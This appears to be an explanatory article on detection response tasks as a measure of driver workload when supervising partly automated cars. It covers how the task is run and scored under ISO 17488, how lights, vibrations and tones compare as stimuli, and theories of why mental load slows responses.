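# Detection response tasks as a measure of driver workload during automated driving

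## What is a detection response task, and why is it given to drivers supervising automation?

In a detection response task (DRT), a driver presses a button in response to a light, tone or vibration that comes every 3 to 5 seconds. Researchers record the response time, measured from the start of the stimulus to the button press, and the hit rate, which is the share of stimuli the driver answers within the time limit. They treat slow or missed responses as signs of mental workload, meaning the share of a person's limited mental resources that a task takes up. Researchers first used the method to compare devices used while driving, such as radios and phones, and now also use it with drivers whose cars steer themselves.

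In a typical road test with a partly automated car, the driver sits at the wheel on a motorway while the car holds its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. A vibrating motor about a centimetre across rests on the driver's collarbone, and the driver wears a small switch on one finger. The motor buzzes every few seconds, and each time the driver presses the switch against the steering wheel. Otherwise, the driver only watches the road and the car. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) describes this hardware, and *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) recounts a road study that used vibrations and a switch to test drivers of partly automated cars.

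### What the car leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual classification of automated driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, partial automation, the system controls both steering and speed, for example by combining lane centring with a cruise control that adapts to the traffic ahead. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, summarises the driver's role at this level as "You drive, you monitor." The driver must supervise the system throughout, and notice and respond to objects and events, because the system cannot recognise or respond to all of them.

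At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, and the person in the driver's seat need not supervise it. That person must still take over when the system issues a takeover request, and must react to an obvious mechanical failure such as a broken suspension part. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the levels, gives a "traffic jam chauffeur" as an example of Level 3. A Level 2 driver's continuous duty to supervise competes with the DRT's button presses, but a Level 3 user may have no driving duty until the takeover request, so the DRT then measures the demand of whatever else that person is doing or thinking about.

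SAE's levels describe the role that a design assigns to the driver, whether or not the driver fulfils it. We therefore cannot tell from a car being at Level 2 how hard its driver is concentrating. The classification has critics, but Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the prevalent one in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*.

In manual driving, researchers can look for signs of strain in the driving itself. They compare how far the car wanders in its lane, or how unevenly the driver holds a speed, between an easy condition and a hard one. When automation controls steering and speed, these measures describe the car's controller instead of the driver. The car would keep its lane equally well whether the driver was attentive, daydreaming or asleep. For this reason, Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher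 cognitive load*, rule out lane keeping and similar measures for automated driving.

Other measures of workload also have limitations. Researchers can stage an emergency and time the driver's reaction, but they cannot do so often without teaching the driver to expect it. Nine of the studies tabulated in *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on attention during automated driving, used a single critical event. Questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, on which people rate their workload on six scales, are usually given after the drive and cannot show when workload rose or fell. Heart rate can be measured continuously, but it also changes with movement, breathing and speech. A DRT presents a stimulus every four seconds on average, so it yields about 150 readings in ten minutes, in the same form whether the driver or the car is steering.

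### Mental workload and spare capacity

Mental workload has no single agreed definition. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the concept, lists dozens, including a group of sixteen based on limited processing capacity or cognitive resources. Most DRT research uses a definition of this kind. Stapel and colleagues define workload as the ratio of a task's demands to the resources available to meet them. Spare capacity is the person's capacity minus those demands. Workload can therefore rise because the task has become harder or because the person has become tired.

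The idea of a limited capacity goes back to Daniel Kahneman, who in 1973 described attention as one finite pool, so that two activities interfere whenever together they use up the pool. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, explain why later researchers found this too simple. Christopher Wickens described experiments in which people did two tasks at once with no loss on either, even when one became more difficult, which should not happen if both draw on one pool. He proposed several pools, with separate resources for seeing and hearing, for verbal and spatial material, and for perceiving and responding. Two tasks interfere to the extent that they need the same resources. A driver can follow a spoken direction more easily than a written one because the driver's eyes are already on the road.

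ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), the international standard for the DRT, draws on both ideas. It treats the eyes, hands and other channels as resources tied to particular senses or movements. Above them it places cognitive control, a single, strongly limited resource that belongs to no one sense. Cognitive control is the capacity for planning, making decisions, holding information in mind and overriding habits. The standard defines cognitive load as the demand that a task makes on cognitive control.

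Responding to the buzzer is a secondary task, so the driver gives priority to the main task and responds with whatever attention is left. If the main task becomes more demanding, the driver responds later or not at all. To measure the workload of a phone call, researchers compare responses during driving alone with responses during driving and talking, and attribute the difference to the call. To measure the effect of automation, they compare responses on the same road with the system off and on. The buzzer is easy to notice and requires no decision, so a change in response time should reflect the driver's state more than the difficulty of the signal.

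This reasoning rests on three assumptions, any of which can fail. The first is that the driver puts the main task first, because a driver who treats the buzzer as a game will respond quickly at the expense of watching the road. The second is that the two tasks depend on something in common. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, describe this as either a shared pool or a bottleneck that admits one task at a time, and they caution that some pairs of tasks share neither. The third is that capacity stays roughly constant between the conditions being compared, which is doubtful on a long, dull drive.

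Boehm and colleagues tested the DRT on people supervising a simulated fleet of three, five or seven drones. The drones constantly used up fuel, and participants had to check the levels and order refuelling. DRT performance differed between the fleet sizes, as expected if it tracks workload. This result supports using a DRT on monitoring work, at least when the monitoring is busy. Supervising an automated car on a motorway is a different sort of job, because the driver may go for hours without having to do anything.

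### Two opposite expectations

The simplest expectation is that supervising should involve less workload than driving, because the car has taken over two continuous jobs, and that drivers should therefore press the button sooner. Stapel and colleagues adopted this hypothesis before they put sixteen drivers in a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways. Earlier questionnaire studies, most of them in simulators, had also suggested that automation lowers workload.

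There is also a good argument that partial automation increases workload. It takes over lane keeping and distance keeping, which practised drivers do largely by habit and with little attention. A driver who is steering knows what the car is about to do, but one who is supervising has to work out whether the car has registered a lorry drifting across the line, and be ready in case it has not. If this adds work, responses should be slower when the automation is on, as Stapel and colleagues found. Biondi gives both expectations equal weight. The disagreement was still unresolved when *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) contrasted studies that reported a reduction in workload with a meta-analysis that found no significant reduction.

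During a single journey, a driver might find an empty motorway easier with the system on and a crowded interchange harder. The average workload for the whole journey would then hide both effects.

A fall in workload would not necessarily be an improvement, because performance suffers when workload is too low as well as when it is too high. When demands exceed a person's capacity, performance drops even though they try harder. For example, a driver who is negotiating a junction while arguing on the phone may miss a cyclist. Between the two extremes is a broad range in which people can cope with changes in demand without much visible change in performance.

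Underload is workload so low that performance suffers. It is harder to explain, since a person with plenty of spare capacity ought to respond well. Young and Stanton propose that capacity shrinks to fit an undemanding task, so a driver who has had little to do for half an hour has less capacity available when something happens. Underload need not feel restful. Stapel and colleagues point out that drivers who notice themselves becoming drowsy may work to stay alert, which raises their workload again. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of how drivers take back control, those who only monitored the automation reported more workload than those who also had another task. The study attributes this to passive supervision, which leaves drivers' attention diffuse without resting it.

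The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect signals over a period of monitoring. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s and 1950s, in work on radar operators and with a laboratory test now known as Mackworth's clock. According to McWilliams and Ward, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. Long sessions, low demands and rare signals all make it more likely, and supervising a car on a motorway combines all three. They cite an analysis of one automated vehicle in which the driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two to four hours at 65 miles per hour. McWilliams and Ward give two possible causes of the decline, which are mind-wandering and fatigue from sustaining attention on a task that offers little to attend to.

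Overload and underload can both delay a button press, and researchers have accordingly read the same slow responses in opposite ways.

### From lights on the windscreen to an ISO standard

The DRT grew out of research on drivers' peripheral vision. In a road experiment published in 1986, Toshiaki Miura projected spots of light onto the windscreen and found that drivers reacted to them more slowly as traffic grew denser. He took this as evidence that the useful field of view shrinks under load. In 1999, Wim van Winsum, Marieke Martens and a colleague at TNO Human Factors, a Dutch research institute, used the effect to create a measure of workload, which they called the peripheral detection task.

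The following year Martens and van Winsum, in *Measuring distraction*, reported results from 54 drivers in a simulator. Every 3 to 5 seconds, a small red square appeared for one second to the left of the driver's line of sight and slightly above the horizon, and drivers responded by pressing a switch on the index finger. When the vehicle ahead braked without warning on a rural road, the share of squares that drivers missed was five times as high as in ordinary driving on that road. Spoken warnings from a driver support system also worsened detection, but vibration warnings had no significant effect.

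Martens and van Winsum used the same data to check Miura's explanation. If load narrowed the field of view, detection in the critical situations should have worsened most for the squares farthest from the centre, but the angle made no difference. They concluded that load makes attention more selective without narrowing the field of view. This weakened the case for keeping the signal at the edge of view. There was also a practical reason to move it, since a driver checking a mirror can miss a light on the windscreen whatever the workload. Later versions of the task put the light on a head mount or replaced it with vibrations or tones.

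*Measuring Driver Visual Distraction with a Peripheral Detection Task*, by Olsson and Burns and also from 2000, reported an early trial on real roads. Eleven people with usable data drove a Volvo while they tuned the radio, played a particular CD track or counted backwards. On the motorway, their mean response time was 643 milliseconds when they were only driving, 812 while counting and 832 while handling the CD player. The hit rate fell from 81 per cent to 49 and 40 per cent respectively. The counting result is more informative because counting occupies neither the eyes nor the hands. The exact figures deserve little weight with only eleven drivers. Olsson and Burns suggested that the method might one day provide a pass mark for in-car devices, for example a hit rate of at least 65 per cent, but acknowledged that nobody had yet established where the line between safe and unsafe should lie.

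Carmakers then began to offer voice control, head-up displays and other interfaces meant to keep the driver's eyes on the road. Existing ISO standards measured glances or viewing time, which are of little use for assessing a device operated by voice. Another standard method, a simulated lane-change test, is affected by both cognitive load and looking away from the road, and cannot separate the two. ISO put a draft DRT standard to a vote in 2015 and published it in October 2016 as ISO 17488. Researchers have since used the DRT widely to study smartphone interfaces and infotainment systems, and also to track changes in workload during conversations between drivers and passengers.

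ISO intends the detection response task (DRT) mainly for measuring the demands of secondary tasks, such as phoning or entering a destination. It excludes the demands of controlling the vehicle from moment to moment, though it allows for adaptations that would measure them. Under SAE's definitions, supervising a Level 2 car is part of driving, so it is closer to the demands ISO excludes than to a secondary task. Researchers who give a DRT to drivers supervising automation have therefore adapted the standard to measure the demands of that supervision. By 2021 the practice was still uncommon. Of the twenty papers in McWilliams and Ward's table, which covers Levels 1 to 3, five used some form of detection task, only one of them on the road.

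## How is the task run and scored?

Each trial begins when the motor on the driver's collarbone starts to vibrate and the computer starts a timer. If the driver presses the switch after, for example, 430 milliseconds, the vibration stops at once and the computer records 430 milliseconds as the response time. If the driver does not press, the vibration stops after one second. The computer randomly picks the interval from the start of one vibration to the start of the next, with every value between 3 and 5 seconds equally likely, so the driver cannot learn a rhythm and press in time with it. ISO 17488:2016, the standard for the task, specifies this timing for both lights and vibrations.

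A press counts as a hit if it is the first to begin between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the start of the stimulus. *Detection Response Task (DRT) Evaluation for Driver Distraction Measurement Application*, a study for NHTSA by Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), gives the reasons for these limits. The window is long enough to include drivers who notice the stimulus only as it ends, and the limits are meant to exclude stray presses and attempts to game the task by pressing at random. A press before 100 milliseconds is too early to be a response to the stimulus. Stojmenova and Sodnik cite a laboratory finding that people need about 109 milliseconds to respond even to a very loud sound.

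The limits exclude only some random presses. The window is open for 2.4 seconds out of an average of 4 seconds between stimuli, so a press at a random moment has a 60 per cent chance of falling inside it. A driver who ignored the vibrations and kept tapping would score well, but the surplus presses would reveal this. ISO calls a second press within the window a repeated response and a press after 2,500 milliseconds an unrequested response. Stimuli are at least 3 seconds apart, so the window always closes at least half a second before the next stimulus, and no press can count as a hit for two stimuli.

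### What the standard covers

ISO wrote the standard for testing secondary tasks. It applies to devices that the carmaker installs or the owner adds later, whether they are fixed or portable and whether the driver operates them by hand or by voice. Researchers can run the task in four settings: without driving, with a stand-in for driving such as a video of the road, in a simulator, or in a real car on a track or public road. ISO leaves the experimental protocol and statistical analysis to the researchers, so two studies that follow the standard can differ in drive length or in how they treat extreme values.

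The scope includes two warnings. First, a DRT score has no direct relationship to crash risk. In ISO's example, a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds may be under little cognitive load, but looking away from the road for that long could greatly increase crash risk. Second, if the task under test requires one or more manual inputs per second, DRT responses may be slow because the hand movements for the task and the DRT button interfere with each other, even if the task takes little thought. This matters most for touchscreens and keypads, since supervising a car rarely involves such rapid inputs.

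The first edition of the standard is still in force. ISO confirmed it in a review stage dated May 2022 to April 2025 in its catalogue. ISO has also included the DRT in two related documents. The first is a technical specification on calibration tasks, which help laboratories check how much their participants' performance varies. ISO (2019) added the DRT and a memory task called the n-back to it. The second is a separate standard, ISO (2025), which combines the DRT with the "box task", a driving-like laboratory task, to measure visual-manual and cognitive demand together. It too excludes the demands of driving itself.

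### Lights, vibrations and tones

ISO specifies three kinds of stimulus: a light on a head mount, a light fixed in the car or on a simulator's screen, and a vibration. Some researchers use a tone, which is outside the standard. The table gives ISO's positions for the lights, and most of the advice in the last column comes from Stojmenova and Sodnik.

| Stimulus | Position | What it competes with | When to use it |
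|---|---|---|---|
| Head-mounted light | On a stalk 12 to 13 cm from the eye, 20° to the side and 10° above | Other things to look at | Voice systems and other tasks with little to look at |
| Remote light | On top of the dashboard, or at a fixed place on a simulator's screen | Other things to look at, and any glance or head turn away from the light | Desktop simulators, where drivers need not turn their heads |
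| Vibration | On the collarbone, on the side nearer the car door | Other vibrations, and to some extent the feel of pressing the button | Systems with displays or speech, and changing daylight, but not vibrating seats or steering wheels |
| Tone | No standard position | Speech, warnings and other sounds | Systems with displays and manual controls, purely mental tasks, and changing daylight |

The remote light derives most directly from the peripheral detection task and has the same weakness, since a driver who is looking elsewhere can miss it. Ranney and colleagues gave 48 people all three of ISO's stimuli and found that participants responded especially slowly to the remote light while tuning a radio. The researchers attributed this to a conflict between looking at the radio and looking for the light. The same problem would affect a driver supervising automation, whose job includes checking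 the mirrors and the instrument display. Ranney and colleagues also dimmed the light because, at the brightness ISO specified, participants could detect its glow wherever their heads were turned.

The head-mounted light moves with the driver's head, so turning does not hide it. Ranney and colleagues fixed theirs to the liner of a hard hat. Each eye has a small blind spot, so ISO recommends checking that the light falls outside it. The participant covers the eye farther from the light, looks straight ahead, and confirms that the whole light is visible. During the task, the driver still has to see the light while watching traffic and possibly reading a display.

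A vibration signal leaves the eyes free. Young, Hsieh and Seaman tested 16 people in a laboratory and 15 on the road in *The Tactile Detection Response Task*. Participants heard a series of digits and repeated either the latest one (the 0-back task) or the one before it (the 1-back task). The 1-back task, which requires the same listening and speaking but more memory, lengthened response times by 90 milliseconds in the laboratory and 135 on the road. A harder version of a visual search task, in which participants looked for the largest circle on a screen, did not significantly increase response times. *Evaluation of the TDRT* (Schindhelm and Schmidt, 2015) also found the vibration version sensitive to n-back difficulty.

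These results suggest that responses to vibration track mental load and are little affected by visual load. The visual result is weaker evidence than it seems because participants searched at their own pace and took about three times as long on each hard search as on each easy one. Young and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have slowed down to protect their DRT performance.

A tone also leaves the eyes free, but researchers have not agreed on which one to use. Earlier studies used beeps, broadband noise and more complex sounds, and Stojmenova and Sodnik consider their results almost impossible to compare directly. They recommend a pure tone of 4 kilohertz because human hearing is particularly sensitive to that pitch. A tone of 8 kilohertz also did well in their tests, but older drivers may find it harder to hear. In a later comparison, they played the 4-kilohertz tone at 60 decibels,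 and responses to it slowed more during the n-back task than responses to the remote light or the vibration. They take this as a sign that the tone may be the most sensitive stimulus. But the n-back digits were spoken, so some of the slowing may have come from listening for two sounds at once. *Effects of Task and Presentation Modality in Detection Response Tasks* (Vilimek, Schäfer and Keinath, 2013) gives this kind of interference as a reason to compare tones, lights and vibrations.

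For most purposes, the choice among ISO's three stimuli makes little difference. In a driving simulator, Ranney and colleagues found that the vibration was slightly more sensitive than the lights and gave the most consistent results when they compared two groups of 24 people. When there was no driving task, they found no stimulus better than the others.

Raw response times from different stimuli are not comparable. Stojmenova and Sodnik report that people respond fastest to tones, then to vibrations, and slowest to lights, but Ranney and colleagues generally found slower responses to vibrations than to lights. A stronger stimulus can shorten response times, and the position of a vibrator on the body may also affect them. An average of 450 milliseconds in one study and 550 in another therefore does not show that the second group had a higher workload.

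### Scoring ten stimuli

Suppose a driver receives ten stimuli and responds to the first eight after 390, 400, 420, 435, 455, 470, 510 and 520 milliseconds. The driver does not respond to the ninth, and presses the switch 80 milliseconds after the tenth starts.

The eight responses are hits. The ninth stimulus is a miss, which ISO calls a missing response, and the press at 80 milliseconds is premature. Since ISO defines response time only for hits, the mean response time is the sum of the eight times divided by eight:

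3,600 ÷ 8 = 450 milliseconds.

Including the premature press by mistake would lower the mean to 409 milliseconds and make the driver look faster.

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of stimuli, but ISO leaves out any stimulus that received a premature press. That removes the tenth stimulus, so the hit rate is 8 ÷ 9, or 89 per cent. The published definition is not entirely clear on this point, because it excludes "premature responses to stimuli", which could mean only that such presses are not hits. ISO's 2015 draft more clearly excluded "stimuli responded to prematurely".

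Ranney and colleagues instead divided the hits by all the stimuli, which here would give 8 ÷ 10, or 80 per cent. Stojmenova and Sodnik describe the hit rate in the same way. The two methods can therefore give hit rates nine percentage points apart for the same ten trials, although the gap is smaller when premature presses are rare.

A mean response time calculated only from hits does not reflect misses. Suppose the driver did respond to the ninth stimulus, but only after 2,600 milliseconds. This is outside the window, so it still counts as a miss and the mean stays at 450 milliseconds. A response at 2,400 milliseconds would have been a hit, raising the hit rate to 100 per cent and the mean to 667 milliseconds. Judged by the mean alone, the driver would seem to have done much worse by responding sooner.

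Researchers therefore need to read the mean and the hit rate together. A driver who misses every stimulus at the hardest moments of a drive, and responds promptly at all other times, can have the same mean response time as one who misses none. The median, or middle value, also leaves out misses, but it is less affected than the mean by a single extreme response. In the example, the median is 445 milliseconds without the press at 2,400 and 455 with it.

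### Practice, baselines and comparisons

People usually need some practice before they can respond to the stimulus while driving. If they are still improving during the test, whichever condition comes second will look easier than it is. Young and colleagues let participants practise the DRT until they felt comfortable, then had them combine it with driving for at least ten minutes. Participants also practised each additional task for at least 30 seconds, or two to five attempts. Ranney and colleagues ran a practice trial with the same combination of tasks before each of their 24 test trials, in a session that lasted about seven hours. ISO requires researchers to record whether participants have done a DRT before.

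A response time is hard to interpret without a baseline. For a phone call during simulated driving, the baseline is the response time while driving the same route without the call. When there is no driving task, the baseline is the response time while doing the DRT alone.

The choice of baseline affects what the difference means. A phone call adds listening and speaking as well as thinking, so a comparison with driving alone measures the combined effect of all three. To isolate the effect of thinking, Young and colleagues compared the 1-back with the 0-back instead of with driving alone.

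Most studies compare each driver's response times across conditions, because people differ in how quickly they ordinarily respond. If one driver's response time rises from 350 to 400 milliseconds during a call and another's rises from 600 to 650, the call has slowed both by 50 milliseconds, even though the first driver still responds faster during the call than the second does without it. Comparing one group of drivers on the phone with another group off it could easily miss an effect of this size because of the differences between people. Young and colleagues averaged each participant's response times in each condition, subtracted the easy condition from the hard one, and tested whether the differences were reliably above zero.

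Researchers also have to vary the order of conditions, since drivers may become faster with practice or slower with fatigue. In Ranney and colleagues' study, half the participants began in the simulator and half in a parked car with no driving task, and the order of the stimuli and tasks varied too. This spreads order effects evenly across the conditions but does not remove them from any one person's scores.

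Each condition has to last long enough to give a stable average. Three minutes gives about 45 stimuli. When Ranney and colleagues divided their data into 15-second segments, each with four stimuli at most, the averages in the simulator often rose and fell from one segment to the next. They found that two minutes worked best for detecting differences between tasks. Two minutes gives about 30 stimuli, so one miss still changes the hit rate by more than three percentage points.

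### Outliers and ceiling effects

ISO's window removes impossibly early and very late presses, but it keeps a press at 2,400 milliseconds, which can distort an average, so many researchers apply a further rule. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated*, a road study of partial automation, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) removed values more than three standard deviations (a measure of how widely values are spread) from the mean.

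A rule that excludes values more than three standard deviations from the mean cannot remove anything from a set of ten or fewer values, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. It could not remove the press at 2,400 milliseconds from the example above.

Researchers also risk removing too much data. A very slow response may come from an equipment fault or from the driver scratching an ear, but it may also be a lapse of attention, which researchers studying supervision most need to find. They can guard against discarding such lapses by reporting how many values they removed from each condition. If most came from the automated drives, the cleaned averages would understate the effect of automation.

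When almost everyone responds to almost every stimulus, the hit rate is close to 100 per cent and has little room to show differences between tasks. When Ranney and colleagues tested participants without a driving task, hit rates were so close to perfect that they could not reliably distinguish an easy task from a hard one, though response times still did.

Hit rates were also high in partly automated cars. Lohani and colleagues recorded averages of 96 per cent in manual driving and 95 per cent with automation, and did not analyse them further. A vibration on the skin is harder to overlook than a small light on the windscreen, but a study with such high hit rates has to rely almost entirely on response times.

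### Adapting the task to automated driving

In an ordinary DRT study, researchers add a task while the driver keeps driving, but in a study of partial automation they replace driving with supervising. A difference in response times between driving and supervising may not be due only to mental workload. In manual driving, the hand that presses the switch is also steering, which could delay some presses. This conflict largely disappears when the car steers, so responses could be faster with automation even if supervising took as much thought as driving.

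Lohani and colleagues, for example, tested 71 people with no experience of partial automation, in four models of car, on two motorways in Utah. Participants first learned to switch the automation on and off. They then drove a training route with a researcher in the passenger seat, and began the test only when they could use both the automation and the DRT while driving safely. In each car they drove each motorway once manually and once with automation, in an order that varied between participants. Each of these four drives included about 18 minutes of the DRT, or roughly 270 stimuli.

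The researchers also excluded any stretch in which the driver had to deal with an unusual event, such as pulling over for an emergency vehicle. This made the manual and automated drives more alike, but the scores therefore leave out some of the moments when a driver might have had the most to do.

Lohani and colleagues moved the vibrator from the collarbone to the left upper arm to keep it from interfering with their recording of the heart's electrical activity, which used one electrode on the right collarbone and others at the lower ends of the ribcage. The vibrator was in the same place for manual and automated driving, so the move should not bias a comparison between them. But the move is another reason not to compare the raw response times with those from a study that used the collarbone.

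Stapel and colleagues used a tone for their drives in a Tesla. A tone does not compete with watching the road or checking the instrument display, the main parts of the supervisor's job, but it can compete with the car's warning sounds, conversation or the radio. Researchers who use a tone therefore need to keep these sounds similar in the manual and automated drives.

The position of the switch matters more than it does in a manual car. According to Stojmenova and Sodnik, ISO recommends putting it on the left thumb or index finger in a left-hand-drive car, or on another finger of that hand if the participant prefers. Lohani and colleagues used the left index or middle finger. In both cases, the driver presses the switch against the steering wheel. If drivers took their hands off the wheel when the automation was on, they would have to reach for it before each press, and the extra movement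 would look like extra workload. Lohani and colleagues asked participants to keep their hands on the wheel, in line with most manufacturers' advice.

Experimenters have to tell participants which task comes first. Young and colleagues told participants, "Your main priority is to drive safely," and then asked them to do their best to pay attention to the DRT and the other task. Lohani and colleagues asked participants to respond as quickly as possible but always to put safe driving first. This priority is fairly clear in a manually driven car, since a driver who neglects the steering soon drifts out of the lane. In a partly automated car, a driver may feel that the car is already handling the driving and give more attention to the DRT. Lohani and colleagues also told participants to monitor the road, which makes the driver's supervisory role more explicit, although a quick response to the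 DRT doesn't show that they did so.

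## Why does mental workload slow the response?

Miura gave the earliest explanation, that mental workload narrows the driver's useful field of view, an effect also known as visual tunnelling. If so, workload should slow responses most when lights are far from the line of sight, and should not slow responses to signals that the driver feels or hears.

Neither prediction holds. Martens and van Winsum found that the angle of the light made no difference. In Stojmenova and Sodnik's comparison, the n-back task slowed responses to lights, vibrations and tones. They also warn that the peripheral detection task does not measure the width of the field of view. The field may still narrow under load in some conditions, but narrowing cannot explain why a driver doing mental arithmetic is slow to notice a vibration on the collarbone.

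Mental workload most likely slows the response between sensing the stimulus and starting to move the finger. The delay must arise in a stage that the visual, tactile and auditory versions of the task share. All three end with the same button press, but the press is probably not the source, because conversation and mental arithmetic also slow the response and give the hand nothing extra to do.

### Deliberate control and practised habits

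Experiments with phone calls and other tasks that leave the eyes free have not shown that mental workload slows everything a driver does, including emergency braking. *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance* (Engström, Markkula and Victor, 2017) reviewed these experiments and proposed the cognitive control hypothesis, which is that load impairs the parts of driving that rely on cognitive control but not those that have become automatic. In some experiments, performance on the automatic parts improved under load.

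A task becomes automatic with practice if the same stimulus always calls for the same response. When an object ahead rapidly grows larger in the driver's view, which researchers call looming, the driver nearly always has to brake. Brake lights are less consistent, because drivers often see them come on without needing to brake. In the DRT, the buzz always calls for a press, but most participants have never done the task before. Mental workload should therefore slow responses to brake lights and to the buzz, but not to looming.

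In *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018) explain the difference with a theory from neuroscience. Practice strengthens the brain pathway from a stimulus to its response. A strong pathway works without help from cognitive control, but a weak one needs it. The researchers assume that cognitive control can help only one task at a time, so a driver who is using it to follow a phone call can't also use it to respond to the buzz.

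In several experiments, mental workload slowed some responses but not others. Muttart and colleagues switched off the brake lights of the car ahead in a simulator, so drivers could tell that it was slowing only from looming, the growth of its image as they got closer. Load did not affect their braking unless something farther up the road had given them a warning. Baumann and colleagues hid an obstacle behind a bend, and load delayed the response only of drivers who had passed a warning sign. Mantzke and Keinath found that load slowed responses to the detection response task (DRT) but not to pedestrians who suddenly appeared. *Mind off driving* (Nilsson, 2018) reports that load slowed responses to the DRT but not braking for a car ahead.

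The hypothesis also accounts for a puzzle in older research, in which the delay that load added to braking ranged from 50 to 1,500 milliseconds. In a meta-analysis that Engström and colleagues describe, the delay depended on the initial time gap to the car in front. The fitted lines, in milliseconds with the gap in seconds, were:

without load: braking time = 445 × gap + 286

with load: braking time = 882 × gap − 112

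At a gap of one second, these give 731 milliseconds without load and 770 with it, a delay of 39 milliseconds. At two seconds they give 1,176 and 1,652, a delay of 476. When the gap is short, the car ahead looms almost at once and everyone brakes in response to the looming. Looming takes longer to develop when the gap is long, so drivers without load can respond to the brake lights first, while loaded drivers have to wait for the looming. The gap accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the delay, but the meta-analysis covered only ten conditions, and some of the gaps were estimates because the original papers had not reported them fully.

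The hypothesis explains the harm by the need for control, which could seem circular if that need is inferred from the harm. Engström and colleagues reply that one can judge in advance how automatic a task should be from how consistent it is and how much practice a person has had.

That reply raises a difficulty for the DRT itself. The buzz is consistent, so with enough practice the press ought to become automatic and stop slowing under load. Stapel and colleagues consider the task resistant to this. In the drone study by Boehm and colleagues, 46 people did the DRT in two one-hour sessions on different days. Their response times were about 4 to 5 per cent shorter on the second day, which may partly reflect greater skill with the drones, but managing more drones still slowed their responses. An hour or two of practice evidently does not make the DRT insensitive to workload, though doing it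 on every commute might.

### What the hypothesis predicts for supervising

Experienced drivers keep their lane and distance largely by habit, so automating these tasks should free little cognitive control and responses to the DRT should be no faster. Stapel and colleagues derive this prediction for skilled drivers, although they formally tested the hypothesis that workload would fall.

Supervising an automated car also adds work that requires cognitive control. When the car drifts towards the line, the system usually corrects the drift, but sometimes the driver has to. Because the same drift can require either waiting or steering, even long practice may not make the right response automatic. If drivers often make this judgement, they should respond more slowly to the detection task than they do in manual driving.

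The effect of automation should depend on the driver's experience. Automation could free a good deal of cognitive control in learners who still have to think about steering. Drivers who have owned an automated car for months will have learned its controls and usual behaviour, and Stapel and colleagues expected them to have a lower workload than newcomers when the system was on.

This assumes that the driver is supervising the car. A driver who has stopped checking it may have plenty of cognitive control left to respond to the buzzer.

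### Evidence that builds up to a press

The hypothesis concerns which tasks suffer under load. To find out what changes in the half second between the buzz and the press, researchers use evidence-accumulation models. In the version for tasks with a single response, the senses first register the stimulus. Evidence that something has happened then builds up, with random ups and downs, until it reaches a threshold. At that point the brain sends the command to press. The model has a single boundary because there is only one possible response. Its average is simple:

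mean response time = t0 + a/v

Here t0 is the time outside the decision, which covers registering the stimulus and moving the finger. The threshold, a, is the amount of evidence the person requires, and v is the average rate at which evidence builds up. Dividing a by v gives the decision time, just as dividing a distance by a speed gives a travel time.

Suppose t0 is 200 milliseconds, the threshold a is 1 and the rate v is 4 per second. The decision takes 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 seconds, so the mean response time is 450 milliseconds. Now suppose a phone call raises the mean to 500 milliseconds. The rate could have fallen to 3.33 per second or the threshold could have risen to 1.2, since 1 ÷ 3.33 and 1.2 ÷ 4 both give a decision time of 0.3 seconds. Alternatively, t0 could have risen to 250 milliseconds.

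Researchers can distinguish these explanations by the spread of the response times, but not by their mean. If the random noise has a standard size of 1, the standard deviation of the response times is the square root of a/v³.

| Case | t0 (ms) | a | v (per second) | Mean (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | Responses slower than 800 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phone call | 200 | 1 | 4 | 450 | 125 | 1.8% |
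| Lower rate | 200 | 1 | 3.33 | 500 | 164 | 5.6% |
| Higher threshold | 200 | 1.2 | 4 | 500 | 137 | 3.6% |
| More time outside the decision | 250 | 1 | 4 | 500 | 125 | 2.9% |

A lower rate spreads out the response times most, with some responses coming very late, because the noise is then larger relative to the steady climb. A longer t0 delays every response by 50 milliseconds and leaves the spread unchanged.

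These differences are small in practice. Out of 200 stimuli, the lower rate would produce about eleven responses slower than 800 milliseconds, and the higher threshold about seven. One driver's data from one drive can easily differ by that much by chance, so researchers usually analyse all the drivers together and use the group's results to make each driver's estimates more stable.

If load lowers the rate, the main task is probably using capacity that the DRT also needs, which is the usual explanation for why the DRT works. If load raises the threshold, the driver is waiting for more certainty before pressing, perhaps out of caution or to give the road priority, and may have as much spare capacity as before.

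### Which part of the process changes

Ratcliff and Strayer, in *Modeling Simple Driving Tasks with a One-Boundary Diffusion Model* (2014), applied the single-boundary model to braking. They first checked it on 34 students, who braked for a car ahead (mean response time 789 milliseconds), steered round it (563 milliseconds), and stopped a running counter with a key press (321 milliseconds). The model fitted most people's responses well. Estimates of v correlated across the three tasks at about 0.44 on average, so people who built up evidence quickly in one task tended to do so in the others.

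Ratcliff and Strayer then fitted the model to an earlier simulator experiment on distracted driving. Talking on a phone lowered the rate, raised the threshold, or did both, but the fit could not show which. They had let the rate vary from trial to trial, and in that version of the model the data can determine only two of three quantities: the average rate, its variability and the threshold. The experiment also measured responses to a braking car, so it is only indirect evidence about the DRT.

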